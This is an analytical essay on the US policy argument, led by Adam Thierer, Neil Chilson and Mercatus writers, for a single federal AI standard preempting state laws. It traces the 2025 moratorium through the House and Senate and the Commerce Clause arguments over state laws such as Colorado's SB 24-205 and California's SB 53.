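# The case for one national AI standard made by Adam Thierer, Neil Chilson and Mercatus Center writers

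## What preemption is and where the argument came from (to early 2024)

In the United States, both Congress and the fifty states can make laws about artificial intelligence, and so far the states have made most of them. A small group of free-market policy writers wants Congress to override the states' AI laws and set one light standard for the whole country. Broadly, they argue that AI is a national business and that a company will build less if it must obey many different state rulebooks at once. Most of this argument is older than the AI systems it is now applied to. The main figures are Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington; Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies; and several current and former writers of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. A version of their idea passed the House of Representatives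 in May 2025 and failed in the Senate that July.

### State law, federal law and preemption

States have police powers, a general authority to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. But Congress can act only under powers listed in the Constitution, and the most relevant here is the power over commerce among the states. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives a valid federal law priority over a state law when the two collide, and lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that preemption can happen because the two laws conflict, or because Congress intends to regulate a whole field by itself.

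Courts often have to work out what Congress intended. Express preemption removes some of the guesswork, because Congress writes into the statute which state laws it overrides. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, Congress barred states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. For medical devices, it barred states from setting requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them. The device clause makes sense only because federal device requirements exist, whereas the airline clause doesn't depend on federal price rules, which Congress was cutting back in 1978. Even express wording can leave doubt about which state laws it covers. Courts tend to resolve such doubt in the states' favor (the "presumption against preemption"), though lawyers dispute whether they should do so when the statute has an express clause.

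A preemptive federal standard replaces state rules with a national rule. In the late 1980s, for example, many states were considering food labeling bills, food manufacturers asked Congress to step in, and Congress wrote tough national rules that the states could enforce but not alter. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing certain laws for a fixed period, and Congress need not replace them, although older laws on fraud, discrimination or defective products still apply. In strict legal terms, a federal moratorium on state AI laws is still express preemption, as Frazier and Thierer say.

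In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed a century of new technologies for the Carnegie Endowment and found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may forbid states to legislate in a field only if an associated federal scheme regulates private actors. Frazier and Thierer answer with two examples from the 1990s, an internet tax law and a clause of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 that struck down state barriers to offering telephone service. They say Congress did not substitute a new regime in either case.

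The telephone example is weaker than it looks because the clause was part of a very long statute that also gave a federal agency large new powers, which Thierer himself complains about elsewhere. The airline law is a better precedent, but a narrow one. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the law left the vast majority of state laws about airplanes untouched, and a ban on all state regulation of airplanes would have been unthinkable in 1978. Federal rules on flight safety also stayed in force. So Congress has removed a small class of state rules without replacing them, but it is hard to find a case where it did so for a whole technology.

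### The writers and their institutions

Thierer has argued for some version of this position for more than twenty-five years. He worked at the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, ran the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and spent twelve years as a senior fellow at Mercatus. By March 2023 he was publishing AI studies at R Street, where he is a resident senior fellow. Chilson was Head of AI Policy at the Abundance Institute when he testified in April 2025, urging Congress to preempt restrictive state AI rules (Chilson 2025, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*). The most prominent AI writer at Mercatus was Dean Ball, who also wrote AI policy principles there for state lawmakers. The Mercatus Center's *Dean W. Ball* page now lists him as a former research fellow. The testimony and staff pages that introduce these writers describe the missions of R Street, the Abundance Institute and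 Mercatus but don't list their donors.

### Permissionless innovation

The case for one national standard rests on a belief about new technology that is not specific to states, which Thierer calls permissionless innovation. He wrote a book of that name and announced its second edition on the Technology Liberation Front (2016), a blog whose stated purpose is to keep politicians' hands off the internet. The venture capital firm a16z describes the idea as freedom to innovate without waiting for approval, or "innovate first, regulate later." Under this approach, governments should regulate only as necessary, and only where existing law does not already cover the problem.

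In practice, the principle determines who has to prove what, and when. Under Thierer's default, a developer can release a product without prior approval, and anyone it harms can sue, complain to a consumer protection agency, or rely on the laws against discrimination. Regulators with recall powers can order it off the market. Under the opposing precautionary principle, the developer must first show that the product is acceptable, through a license, a certificate or a formal assessment of its likely effects. Thierer and Chilson say this treats innovators as guilty until proven innocent.

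The permissive default works well when harms are small, appear quickly, and can be remedied with money, but it protects much less against harms that are very large or irreversible. Much of the dispute over AI regulation is about how much of the harm people expect to be very large or irreversible.

The principle also applies to every level of government, so a federal licensing agency would violate it as badly as fifty state ones. Through 2023, Thierer wrote mostly against federal ideas, such as licenses for AI developers or an "FDA for algorithms" (named after the agency that approves drugs). He took up preemption as a means of serving the principle once he had come to see the states as the more likely source of precautionary rules.

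### The 1990s as the model

Thierer's main evidence that the permissive default works is the American internet. In testimony to the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he credited bipartisan decisions of the 1990s with letting digital technology be "born free," and asked Congress to do the same for AI. He argued that the United States would not have come to lead in computing under fifty "State Computer Bureaus" or a single California commission that licensed everyone.

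One of those decisions was the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a policy statement that the private sector should lead online and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. It guided federal agencies but did not preempt any state law.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 preempted state law, and Thierer cites it as a precedent, but his view of the act is much less favorable than that suggests. As a young analyst at Heritage, he worked with congressional committees on the bill and watched it grow from a few pages of deregulation into a 128-page statute. In his chapter of Jamison (2026), *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, he calls the result "a mixed bag at best." He most likes what Congress left out. The act mainly covered telephones, cable and broadcasting, so most of its provisions didn't apply to online services and personal computing,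 a separation he calls an "implicit policy firewall."

By Thierer's account, things went badly inside the firewall. Congress had instructed federal and state regulators to forbear, or refrain from regulating, in certain instances where this would help competition. Thierer cites that instruction to Congress as part of the precedent for AI. Yet in his own history, regulators did the opposite. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote rules on how telephone companies must share their lines with rivals and at what price, and three of its orders ran to 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes. It then spent a decade trying to regulate broadband. Thierer blames Congress for leaving the agency's powers open-ended. Anyone who wants a light federal standard for AI has reason to take this history seriously, since regulators evidently may not follow an instruction to regulate lightly.

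The US digital economy has clearly succeeded, but the figures cited for its success are weak evidence that light regulation was the cause. In the R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution*, Thierer cites federal figures that put the digital economy's gross output at over $4 trillion in 2022 and its value added at a tenth of GDP. He compares the United States with Europe, which regulated more. A post on the Technology Liberation Front puts private funding of AI startups in 2020 at $4 billion in the European Union and $36 billion in the United States. But the same post puts it at $25 billion in China, whose government is not hands-off.

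I think his comparison inside the United States is better evidence, because it looks at two businesses in one country over the same years. The heavily regulated telephone business bogged down in litigation while the lightly regulated online business took off. But the two differed in more than their regulation, since the telephone business had an old network with an owner already in place, while the online business was built on a new technology with almost everything still to be invented.

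Other contributors to the Jamison volume interpret the decade differently. The economist John Mayo thinks the period went well, with falling prices and more than $2 trillion of private investment, but warns that the act's effects are hard to isolate because the internet and mobile phones arrived at the same time. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the act became law, gives much of the credit to government, which auctioned radio spectrum and so launched digital cellular service, paid to connect schools and libraries, and made incumbents deal with their competitors. He also thinks Congress went too far in shielding online platforms from liability for what users post. He concludes that AI needs a new federal commission. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a later FCC chairman, likewise treats the act as a law for creating competition where incumbents controlled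 essential facilities.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford goes further in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, arguing that American tech companies rose because of more foundational features of the country's legal and technological system, which the EU has not managed to copy. The size of the single American market is an obvious candidate for such a feature. If it mattered a lot, that would support the case for uniform rules but not the case for light ones. On balance, the 1990s show that a hands-off policy is compatible with enormous growth, but not how much of that growth the policy produced, let alone how much came from overriding the states in particular.

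### Federalism before AI

In 1999 Thierer published *The Delicate Balance*, a book on federalism and interstate commerce in the information age. In a 2025 summary for the R Street Institute, he says that federalism is not a synonym for "states' rights," and that the Constitution replaced an arrangement under which the states had stifled one another's trade. He writes that Congress preempted conflicting state laws to some degree when railroads, aviation and the internet arrived, and that it should now do the same for AI.

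*Federalism Reform* (Thierer, 1999), a Heritage report he partly adapted from the book, gave Congress seven proposals, almost all of which would have restrained the federal government. Thierer wanted Congress to limit its own ability to preempt state law and to codify a Reagan order that told agencies to avoid uniform national standards wherever possible. As a more radical option, he suggested letting two-thirds of the states veto a federal law that overrode theirs.

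He made an exception for trade between the states, where he wanted Congress to pass what would amount to a "domestic free trade statute." He endorsed a modest test from the law professor Michael DeBow, under which state laws should not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. A state AI law that treats local and distant developers alike would pass that test, so the 1999 position supports much less preemption than Thierer now asks for. However, his complaint then was about federal laws on local matters, such as guns near schools, and an AI model on sale in every state is not a local matter. His view is also partly unchanged, since he already saw federal power over commerce mainly as a tool for removing barriers and distrusted it as a source of new rules. Some people who otherwise share his outlook still worry about federal power. Harper (2024), in *AI Regulation, Preemption, and Democracy*,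 wrote for the free-market American Enterprise Institute that the country needs to slow or stop its growth, in technology as elsewhere.

Between the book and the AI debate, the same reasoning appeared in arguments over state internet taxes and privacy rules. The Technology Liberation Front's *Federalism* (2024) archive includes a 2011 post in which Thierer, drawing on a Mercatus essay he wrote with Véronique de Rugy, opposed a bill to let states make distant online sellers collect sales tax. A 2018 post on the same blog criticized California's privacy law. The post granted that states are normally useful places to try out policy, citing driverless cars and drones, but argued that online privacy rules spill over state borders and that any such rules should be federal.

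### The first applications to AI

Thierer and Chilson applied these ideas to AI together in *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations* (Chilson and Thierer 2022), published in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. They wrote it in their personal capacities for a project of the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal network. They worried about proposals from both parties, at both levels of government, to make companies prove their software treats people fairly.

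They object to government certification of algorithms partly on technical grounds. A machine-learning system gets its behavior from data, so certifying the algorithm before it has been trained is not useful. Developers also release new versions weekly or even daily, and requiring a certificate for each would slow improvement to "the speed of government." They object to the cost of regulation too, citing the European Commission's estimate that one requirement of the EU's proposed AI Act, a quality management system, would cost a firm roughly $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain. They would rather rely on voluntary audits, private certification bodies and existing law.

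Their point about data is right, but it is only an argument against certifying an untrained algorithm. The main federal bill they criticize, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have required larger companies to assess the decision systems they deploy, when the data are already available.

They predicted that state regulation would create "a patchwork of convoluted compliance regimes." The evidence for this in 2022 was mixed. Several of the state measures they list would only have set up study commissions, and the governor of Arizona vetoed one of those. Others were more substantial, including a District of Columbia proposal to hold businesses responsible for bias in automated decisions and a California law requiring assessments before companies launch online services that children are likely to use. They wanted less regulation from everyone, and did not call for federal preemption in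 the paper.

Thierer called for preemption fourteen months later, in a newspaper column and in the Technology Liberation Front's *We Need Federal Preemption of State & Local AI Regulation* (2024). He now wanted Congress to follow the internet framework of the 1990s and preempt "most of the state and local constraints" on AI. As far as he could tell, no AI bill then before Congress would do this, and he feared that anything Congress did pass would add federal mandates and agencies while leaving the state ones in place.

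The fear has some historical basis even when Congress does preempt state law. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that the federal regulators of drugs and nuclear power, both set up to serve national markets, have drawn criticism for slowing innovation far more than safety required. A writer who distrusts the states and doesn't much trust Congress has an obvious reason to prefer a law that blocks state rules without adding federal ones. Later in 2024 Thierer suggested such a law, in the form of a moratorium. In the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, he says he modeled it on the internet tax law of 1998.

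## The patchwork argument and the learning period moratorium (May 2024 to July 2025)

Thierer published his proposal for a "learning period" moratorium with the R Street Institute on May 29, 2024, twelve days after Colorado's governor signed the first broad state law on AI. It would have applied to the federal government as well as the states, while the version that reached Congress a year later applied only to the states.

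### What Thierer proposed

The moratorium would rule out a new general-purpose AI regulator and any licensing of AI. Congress would also block "open-ended algorithmic liability," a phrase Thierer didn't define, and preempt state and local rules that interfered with a competitive national market in AI services. Existing law on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property would still apply. Thierer didn't say how long the moratorium would last.

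He thought a federal standard would need carve-outs for education, insurance and law enforcement, and he accepted that other matters would also stay with the states because AI touches almost every field. Where a national framework proved unworkable, he wanted states to agree on light rules among themselves, perhaps through multistate compacts. Meanwhile, federal agencies would review their existing rules. Thierer (2024) presented the plan to Congress's Joint Economic Committee six days later and explained that this review would show which gaps needed a targeted remedy.

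Thierer argued that a moratorium would give developers breathing space, which he thought mattered most for small firms and open-source projects, and give policymakers time to learn which problems deserved new rules. The moratorium would more reliably provide breathing space than help policymakers learn. Several years without state AI laws would usefully show how well older laws work for AI, but would produce no evidence about how AI-specific rules work, because no state could try one. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, gives the example of deepfake pornography, where states legislated first and Congress followed.

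By April 2025 Thierer was presenting the pause as a second choice. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told a House working group that Congress would ideally preempt the state barriers outright, but that the proper scope of preemption was legally difficult and politically contentious. He doubted that Congress could yet agree on what a federal framework should contain, and a pause would let it postpone that decision.

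At a minimum, he wanted the pause to stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models. His example was California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after several California Democrats in Congress asked him to.

Thierer offered two precedents for his proposal. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state and local governments from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 limited federal regulation of the new business of human spaceflight. Thierer's proposal would have restricted both the states and federal agencies. Congress first passed the tax ban for three years and made it permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight moratorium now runs to 2028.

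O'Donoghue objects that the tax law dealt with one narrow question, while an AI moratorium would keep states from regulating a whole field. She is right about the scope. Frazier and Thierer point out that Congress did not replace the old tax regimes with a new one, but that addresses a different objection.

### Counting bills

The case for acting quickly rested on the number of AI bills being proposed. Thierer cited over 700 federal and state proposals in May 2024, and later 743 for all of 2024. By the end of March 2025, he was citing more than 900. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, reported that the total had reached 1,000 in just over four months, or almost eight new bills a day.

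A bill has no legal force until it passes, and most bills don't pass. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, itself hostile to the state laws, cites the National Conference of State Legislatures for roughly 100 measures adopted or enacted in 2025, at most a tenth of the bills. Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that not all of the thousand will pass, and they like some of them, such as bills to study how governments use AI and a Montana law protecting a "right to compute." Thierer was less careful at the end of June, when he wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws" across the nation.

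Frazier and Thierer single out safety rules for frontier models and broad rules against algorithmic discrimination as especially harmful. In May 2025 Colorado had the only broad law of either type, and it had not taken effect. Virginia nearly became the second state with one. Its Senate passed a bill by 21 votes to 19, but the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed it on March 24, according to *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

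The count is therefore better evidence of what companies might face than of what they faced at the time. Dean Ball's February 2025 essay *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, still gives a decent reason not to wait. He argued that once states pass these laws, their representatives in Washington will be reluctant to take the power away from them, so preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

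### Colorado as the worked example

Colorado's SB 24-205 covers AI used in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, schooling, loans and insurance. Ball explains that under this family of laws, a business that uses AI as a "substantial factor" in such a decision must keep a risk management plan and write an impact assessment for each use. Developers must give their customers the information they need to do this. Both the developer and the business may be liable for negligence if the system discriminates.

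The law's reach depends on what counts as a "substantial factor." An employer might ask ChatGPT to filter résumés and then choose among the ones that remain, so that the software doesn't make the decision but does determine who is considered. Another might advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees it. Ball could not tell whether the state would require an impact assessment from the second employer. New York City's 2021 hiring law used a narrower definition, covering only decisions that AI effectively made by itself, and critics complained that employers could avoid the law with a cursory human review. A Colorado task force spent months on the definition and reported in January 2025 that the parties still firmly disagreed.

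Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill but criticized it. He warned of "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" and asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach." Thierer repeatedly quotes this statement, but he is inconsistent about what would create the complex regime. In his April 2025 filing, he blames a patchwork of state laws. In his testimony to the House in May, he blames Colorado's own law, which is also how Ball reads the statement. If one law is hard to obey by itself, it would be just as hard to obey if Congress enacted it nationwide. Polis also worried about the patchwork, and by May 2025 he had endorsed a federal moratorium.

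There is a similar difficulty with Thierer's complaint that the state bills define "developer," "deployer" and even "artificial intelligence" in conflicting ways. Lawmakers from more than 45 states had joined a working group that, by Frazier and Thierer's account, aimed for a uniform law on AI discrimination. Ball found that the resulting bills still varied considerably but shared mechanisms and often identical wording, some of it from the European Union's AI Act. This is close to the harmonized state framework that Thierer had suggested as a fallback, except that he wanted it light. Much of his objection is to what the bills require, and would apply even if all fifty states passed the same text.

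Where state laws do differ, they have so far created extra work for companies. O'Donoghue noted that Colorado and Utah require different disclosures, so a company needs a separate process for each. But she knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once.

### What compliance would cost

Thierer's testimony cites Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute on costs. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) started from California's official assessment of two new rules under its consumer privacy act, because Colorado's law has similar provisions. One rule requires businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data, and the other lets consumers opt out of automated decisions.

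California's economists estimated that the risk assessment would take each business 120 hours in the first year, which comes to $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40. They estimated that the automated-decision rule would take 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time, or $21,874 to $32,810. Each later year would cost 15 to 30 percent as much. The act covers 52,326 businesses. The economists didn't know how many of them the rules would affect, so they averaged three scenarios, in which the rules applied to a quarter, half and all of them.

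Rinehart thinks the averaging is a mistake and assumes instead that every business has to comply. On that basis, he estimates that ten years of costs would total $8 billion to $12 billion for risk assessments and $31 billion to $49 billion for automated decisions.

These totals look about ten times too large. If all 52,326 businesses spend $6,768 in the first year, the cost is $354 million. Nine more years at 30 percent of that amount add $956 million, for a total of $1.3 billion, compared with Rinehart's $12 billion. Discounting future costs, as he does, can only lower the total. The same calculation for automated decisions, at the full 360 hours, gives $6.4 billion, compared with his $49 billion.

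The slip doesn't affect the per-business figures. A firm subject to both rules would spend roughly $29,000 to $40,000 in the first year, which is trivial for a large company but painful for a very small one.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. For the first year of risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours, compared with the official estimate of 120, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. He calls all of these estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots' answers as a gut check. They are not reliable enough for much more. Official estimates of paperwork are unreliable too. A 2018 federal review he cites found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

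A bigger gap in the patchwork argument is that all of these figures cover the cost of only one state's rules. The argument depends on the added cost of a second and third set of rules that differ from the first, which Rinehart, Thierer and Ball do not estimate. Ball cites a European estimate that the AI Act would typically add 5 to 15 percent to companies' AI spending, but the AI Act is a single law for the whole European Union.

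The claim about small firms is stronger, because a small firm has less revenue to spread the fixed cost of lawyers and paperwork over. O'Donoghue accepts it, though she opposed the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, also granted that preemption would in principle make rules consistent and compliance simpler. But states can protect small firms by exempting them. New York's proposed RAISE Act, the frontier safety bill that Frazier and Thierer use as their opening example, applied only to the largest models.

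### What Mercatus writers added

Ball was a research fellow at Mercatus when he wrote his essay, and the Mercatus Center lists it among his commentary. Most of it argues that Colorado-style laws aren't worth their cost, and preemption comes up only at the end. Ball accepts that algorithms sometimes discriminate, and describes a hospital algorithm that recommended less care for Black patients because it was trained on records showing that hospitals had spent less on them. He thinks developers can catch many such faults in testing, and existing civil rights and consumer law can deal with the rest. That is plausible when the victim knows an algorithm was involved. But a job applicant may never find out that a program rejected their résumé, and impact assessments written in advance are partly meant for such cases.

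Two months later, Ball (2025) proposed an alternative to state rules in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, would certify frontier developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. Thierer's pause offered developers similar relief from new liability without requiring them to meet any standard.

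After the Senate vote, Ryan Hauser, also a research fellow at Mercatus, said in Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* that competition with China left the United States too little room for mistakes of that size. He added that a major AI breakthrough or accident might create the electoral pressure for Congress to act.

Mercatus itself has otherwise published little on preemption. An older version of its *Technology and Innovation* page lists several pieces on SB 1047 but no title about preempting state AI laws. *What's Next for Mercatus in 2026* (2026), which sets out the center's position, favors accountability after the fact and opposes licensing, citing Hauser's work, but does not mention the states. Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued for preemption in 2024, but they did so in the online journal Lawfare.

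### The House version

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to H.R. 1, the budget package they called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House passed the bill on May 22, the day after Thierer testified in favor of the moratorium. The House version of the moratorium differed a good deal from his original design, and the Senate changed it further.

| | Thierer, May 2024 | H.R. 1, House text | Blackburn-Cruz compromise |
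|---|---|---|---|
| Governments bound | Federal, state and local | State and local | State and local |
| Length | Not stated | Ten years | Five years |
| Main target | New AI regulators, licensing and liability; state rules that impede a national market | State laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | Broadly the same, tied to federal broadband money |
| What states keep | Education, insurance, law enforcement; existing general laws | Laws that ease AI deployment or treat AI like comparable software | Adds consumer protection, child safety and rights of publicity, within limits |

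The House dropped the half of Thierer's proposal that restrained the federal government, along with the exemptions for particular subjects. His version would have exempted a state rule on insurers' use of AI, but the House text would have allowed such a rule only if it treated comparable systems without AI the same way. Thierer had asked for a pause on new rules, while the House would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws they already had. He still supported the House version, since he had less to fear from federal regulators with the Trump administration in office. His April filing had welcomed the administration's policies as a "much-needed course-correction."

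Critics' main objection was that no federal rule would replace the state ones. O'Donoghue calls the moratorium a prohibition rather than preemption, and points out that even the tobacco companies expected to accept warning labels in return when they asked Congress to override state smoking rules in 1965. The Institute for Law & AI says the moratorium would have virtually eliminated targeted state AI laws and replaced them with nothing.

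Frazier and Thierer reply that older laws would still cover AI, and that Congress could still pass AI laws during the ten years. This is true, and it rebuts the claim that AI would have gone unregulated, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about harms that older law misses. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, extended an existing right over one's name and likeness to AI imitations of a voice, and O'Donoghue expected the moratorium to void it. A company already free of state rules also has little reason to press Congress for federal ones. Frazier and Thierer called the content of any later federal rules "secondary" to removing the states' power.

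### The trouble with "generally applicable"

Much of that reply depends on states keeping their generally applicable laws, so it matters which laws count as generally applicable. The House text didn't define "regulating," and it covered any automated process that issues a score or recommendation to materially influence a human decision. Frazier and Thierer conceded that the text's reach was unclear and that courts might read it narrowly.

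They advised states to write laws that don't single out AI. Instead of banning AI-driven discrimination in lending, for example, a state might strengthen its discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending." But automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium named, so such a rule would probably have been blocked unless it also covered comparable lending decisions made without automation. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer praised the moratorium for limiting "backdoor AI regulation" through rules on automated decision-making. A state's lawyers would have had a hard time with such different advice from the moratorium's defenders.

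In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI reports finding no case that does much to clarify what "generally applicable" would mean for AI, and it expects the courts to take years to settle the question. A five-year pause might have been largely over by then.

### The Senate

Budget bills of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate version therefore tied the moratorium to a $42 billion broadband program, so states regulating AI risked losing money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, allowed the provision.

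The harder problem was opposition among Republicans. By mid-June, Rand Paul, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley all opposed the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* reports that 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general were among its critics, while the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported it.

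At the end of June, Blackburn, who was worried about the moratorium's effect on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, its main sponsor. The deal halved the pause to five years and exempted laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The privacy group EPIC (2025) said this arguably undid the exemptions, since a law against AI imitations of singers necessarily burdens AI. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) called the deal worse than the original.

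Thierer backed the compromise in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. He thought the exemptions only restated what was already true and that a five-year pause was a good start. He expected the abuse to come from states instead, which would stretch "generally applicable" to pass AI rules under another name. Both fears were reasonable, because the wording gave courts little guidance on what counted as an undue burden.

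The compromise collapsed almost at once. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, and within a week Blackburn's office was celebrating its removal. The vote was a clear rejection, as Hung (2026) writes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, but the margin understates the moratorium's support. Only one senator voted to keep it, so nearly all of its supporters in the Senate must have voted to strike it.

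## The interstate commerce argument and narrower preemption (July 2025 to early 2026)

After the Senate struck the moratorium in July 2025, Thierer put more weight on a constitutional argument. In a City Journal essay later that month, he complained that California and New York wanted to regulate frontier models "in an extraterritorial manner," meaning they would govern what companies do outside those states. By September he was also proposing a narrower measure to Congress that would override particular kinds of state law and leave most questions about how people use AI to the states.

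### Two claims about commerce

Supporters of preemption often conflate two constitutional claims. The first is that Congress may override state AI laws, because the Commerce Clause gives it power over commerce among the states and AI companies sell the same products in every state. Even critics accept this claim. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) writes that Congress undoubtedly has the authority to preempt some of these laws.

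The second claim is that some state AI laws are already invalid, whatever Congress does. It relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on the states that courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce. Congress can override a state law simply because it thinks a national rule would be better, but a court must find that the law fails a legal test, which is hard to prove.

The Supreme Court set out the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A law that treats in-state and out-of-state business alike, and affects interstate commerce only incidentally, stands unless its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its supposed local benefits. The Court struck down an Arizona rule that required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, which was meant to enhance the growers' reputation. It added that the case did not involve a safety law, an area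 where states have long had more room to regulate.

Thierer made both claims in his September 2025 testimony to the House. He said courts may reject state laws whose costs to interstate commerce "substantially outweigh" their local benefits, and urged Congress not to wait for the courts. His wording sets a lower bar than *Pike*. He took the point from Perault and Ramaswamy's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), published by the venture capital firm a16z.

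The Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, and producers objected that the law would change farming across the country. The Court held that such an extraterritorial effect does not by itself invalidate a state law. It also rejected the producers' *Pike* claim. Farmers could convert all their operations, set aside some of their pigs for California, or stop selling there.

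The doctrine survived *Ross*. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that six of the nine justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test. States still can't control transactions that take place entirely outside their borders. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law that regulated the prices manufacturers charged wholesalers in other states for drugs that eventually reached Minnesota patients.

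### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires developers of large frontier models to publish frameworks that explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to The Hill. It also protects whistleblowers. When its sponsor proposed these provisions that July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that he had left out the developer liability that made SB 1047 so controversial.

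Congress could override SB 53 under the Commerce Clause because the models it covers are sold nationwide. A company asking a court to strike the law down would have a much weaker case. The law doesn't favor Californian companies. If anything, they bear much of the cost, since California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies by Representative Zoe Lofgren's count at the September hearing. The burden is also modest. Even Ball says most frontier developers already write the kind of documents the law requires.

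Perault and Ramaswamy do not discuss SB 53, but two of their objections to New York's similar RAISE Act would apply to it. They doubt that such paperwork makes anyone safer, and they object that the law would make a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about decisions it made there. The doubt about safety is reasonable, but Bullock replies that weighing costs against benefits is a legislature's job, and he expects the best-known state laws on frontier safety to survive a challenge. As for the second objection, under *Ross*, effects outside the state are not enough by themselves to invalidate a law. The law firm MBHB takes the same view of higher compliance costs for people outside the state in *The Viability of Trump's AI Executive Order*.

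### Pigs and AI models

In early 2026 Thierer and Kevin Frazier responded directly to *Ross* in an article on the R Street Institute site. They argue that AI is unlike pork because a developer cannot readily make one version for California and another for everyone else. Frazier directs an AI law program at the University of Texas and had become a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, where Chilson works.

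A farmer can raise the pigs meant for California in a separate pen, but training an AI model is enormously expensive, and Frazier and Thierer say that even the richest companies could not afford to train a model to two different standards. They add that a small change in training can alter how a model behaves for users everywhere. They cite a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which had interfered with a national transport network.

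The article cites Thierer's testimony for the point about two standards, but his prepared statement does not contain it. Frazier made the point at the same hearing, where he called training a second frontier model "a billion dollar undertaking," according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025).

They are right about laws that would change how a model is trained. If California restricted what a model could be trained on, the developer would probably have to apply the rule to the one model it sells everywhere. But people use the model through a product with filters, settings and an interface, which the company can often change from place to place without retraining the model.

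Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* lists ways to do this, including geolocation, identity checks and switching features on or off. Around 2000, courts struck down some state internet laws because websites could not tell where their visitors were. The essay argues that this reasoning is outdated and that the Supreme Court recognized this in 2025 when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. That was a free speech case about websites, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. The essay also says that AI companies already adapt their products to different countries' laws, though it names no such product.

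Frazier told the hearing about a California bill that would have made companion chatbots put factual accuracy above the preferences of a child using them, and asked who would decide whether Santa is real. But a company could plausibly apply that rule only to users it locates in California. Location checks cost money and some users evade them, so a small firm might prefer to run one national version. After *Ross*, that still counts as the firm's choice, even if the alternative is expensive.

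Open models are a harder case. When a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to download, it can't control where people run them. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that even a license forbidding use in New York would be trivially easy to get around, so the developer can't escape New York's law by leaving the state. Pork is different in this respect, and a court might give that difference weight if a state made open developers liable for what others do with their models.

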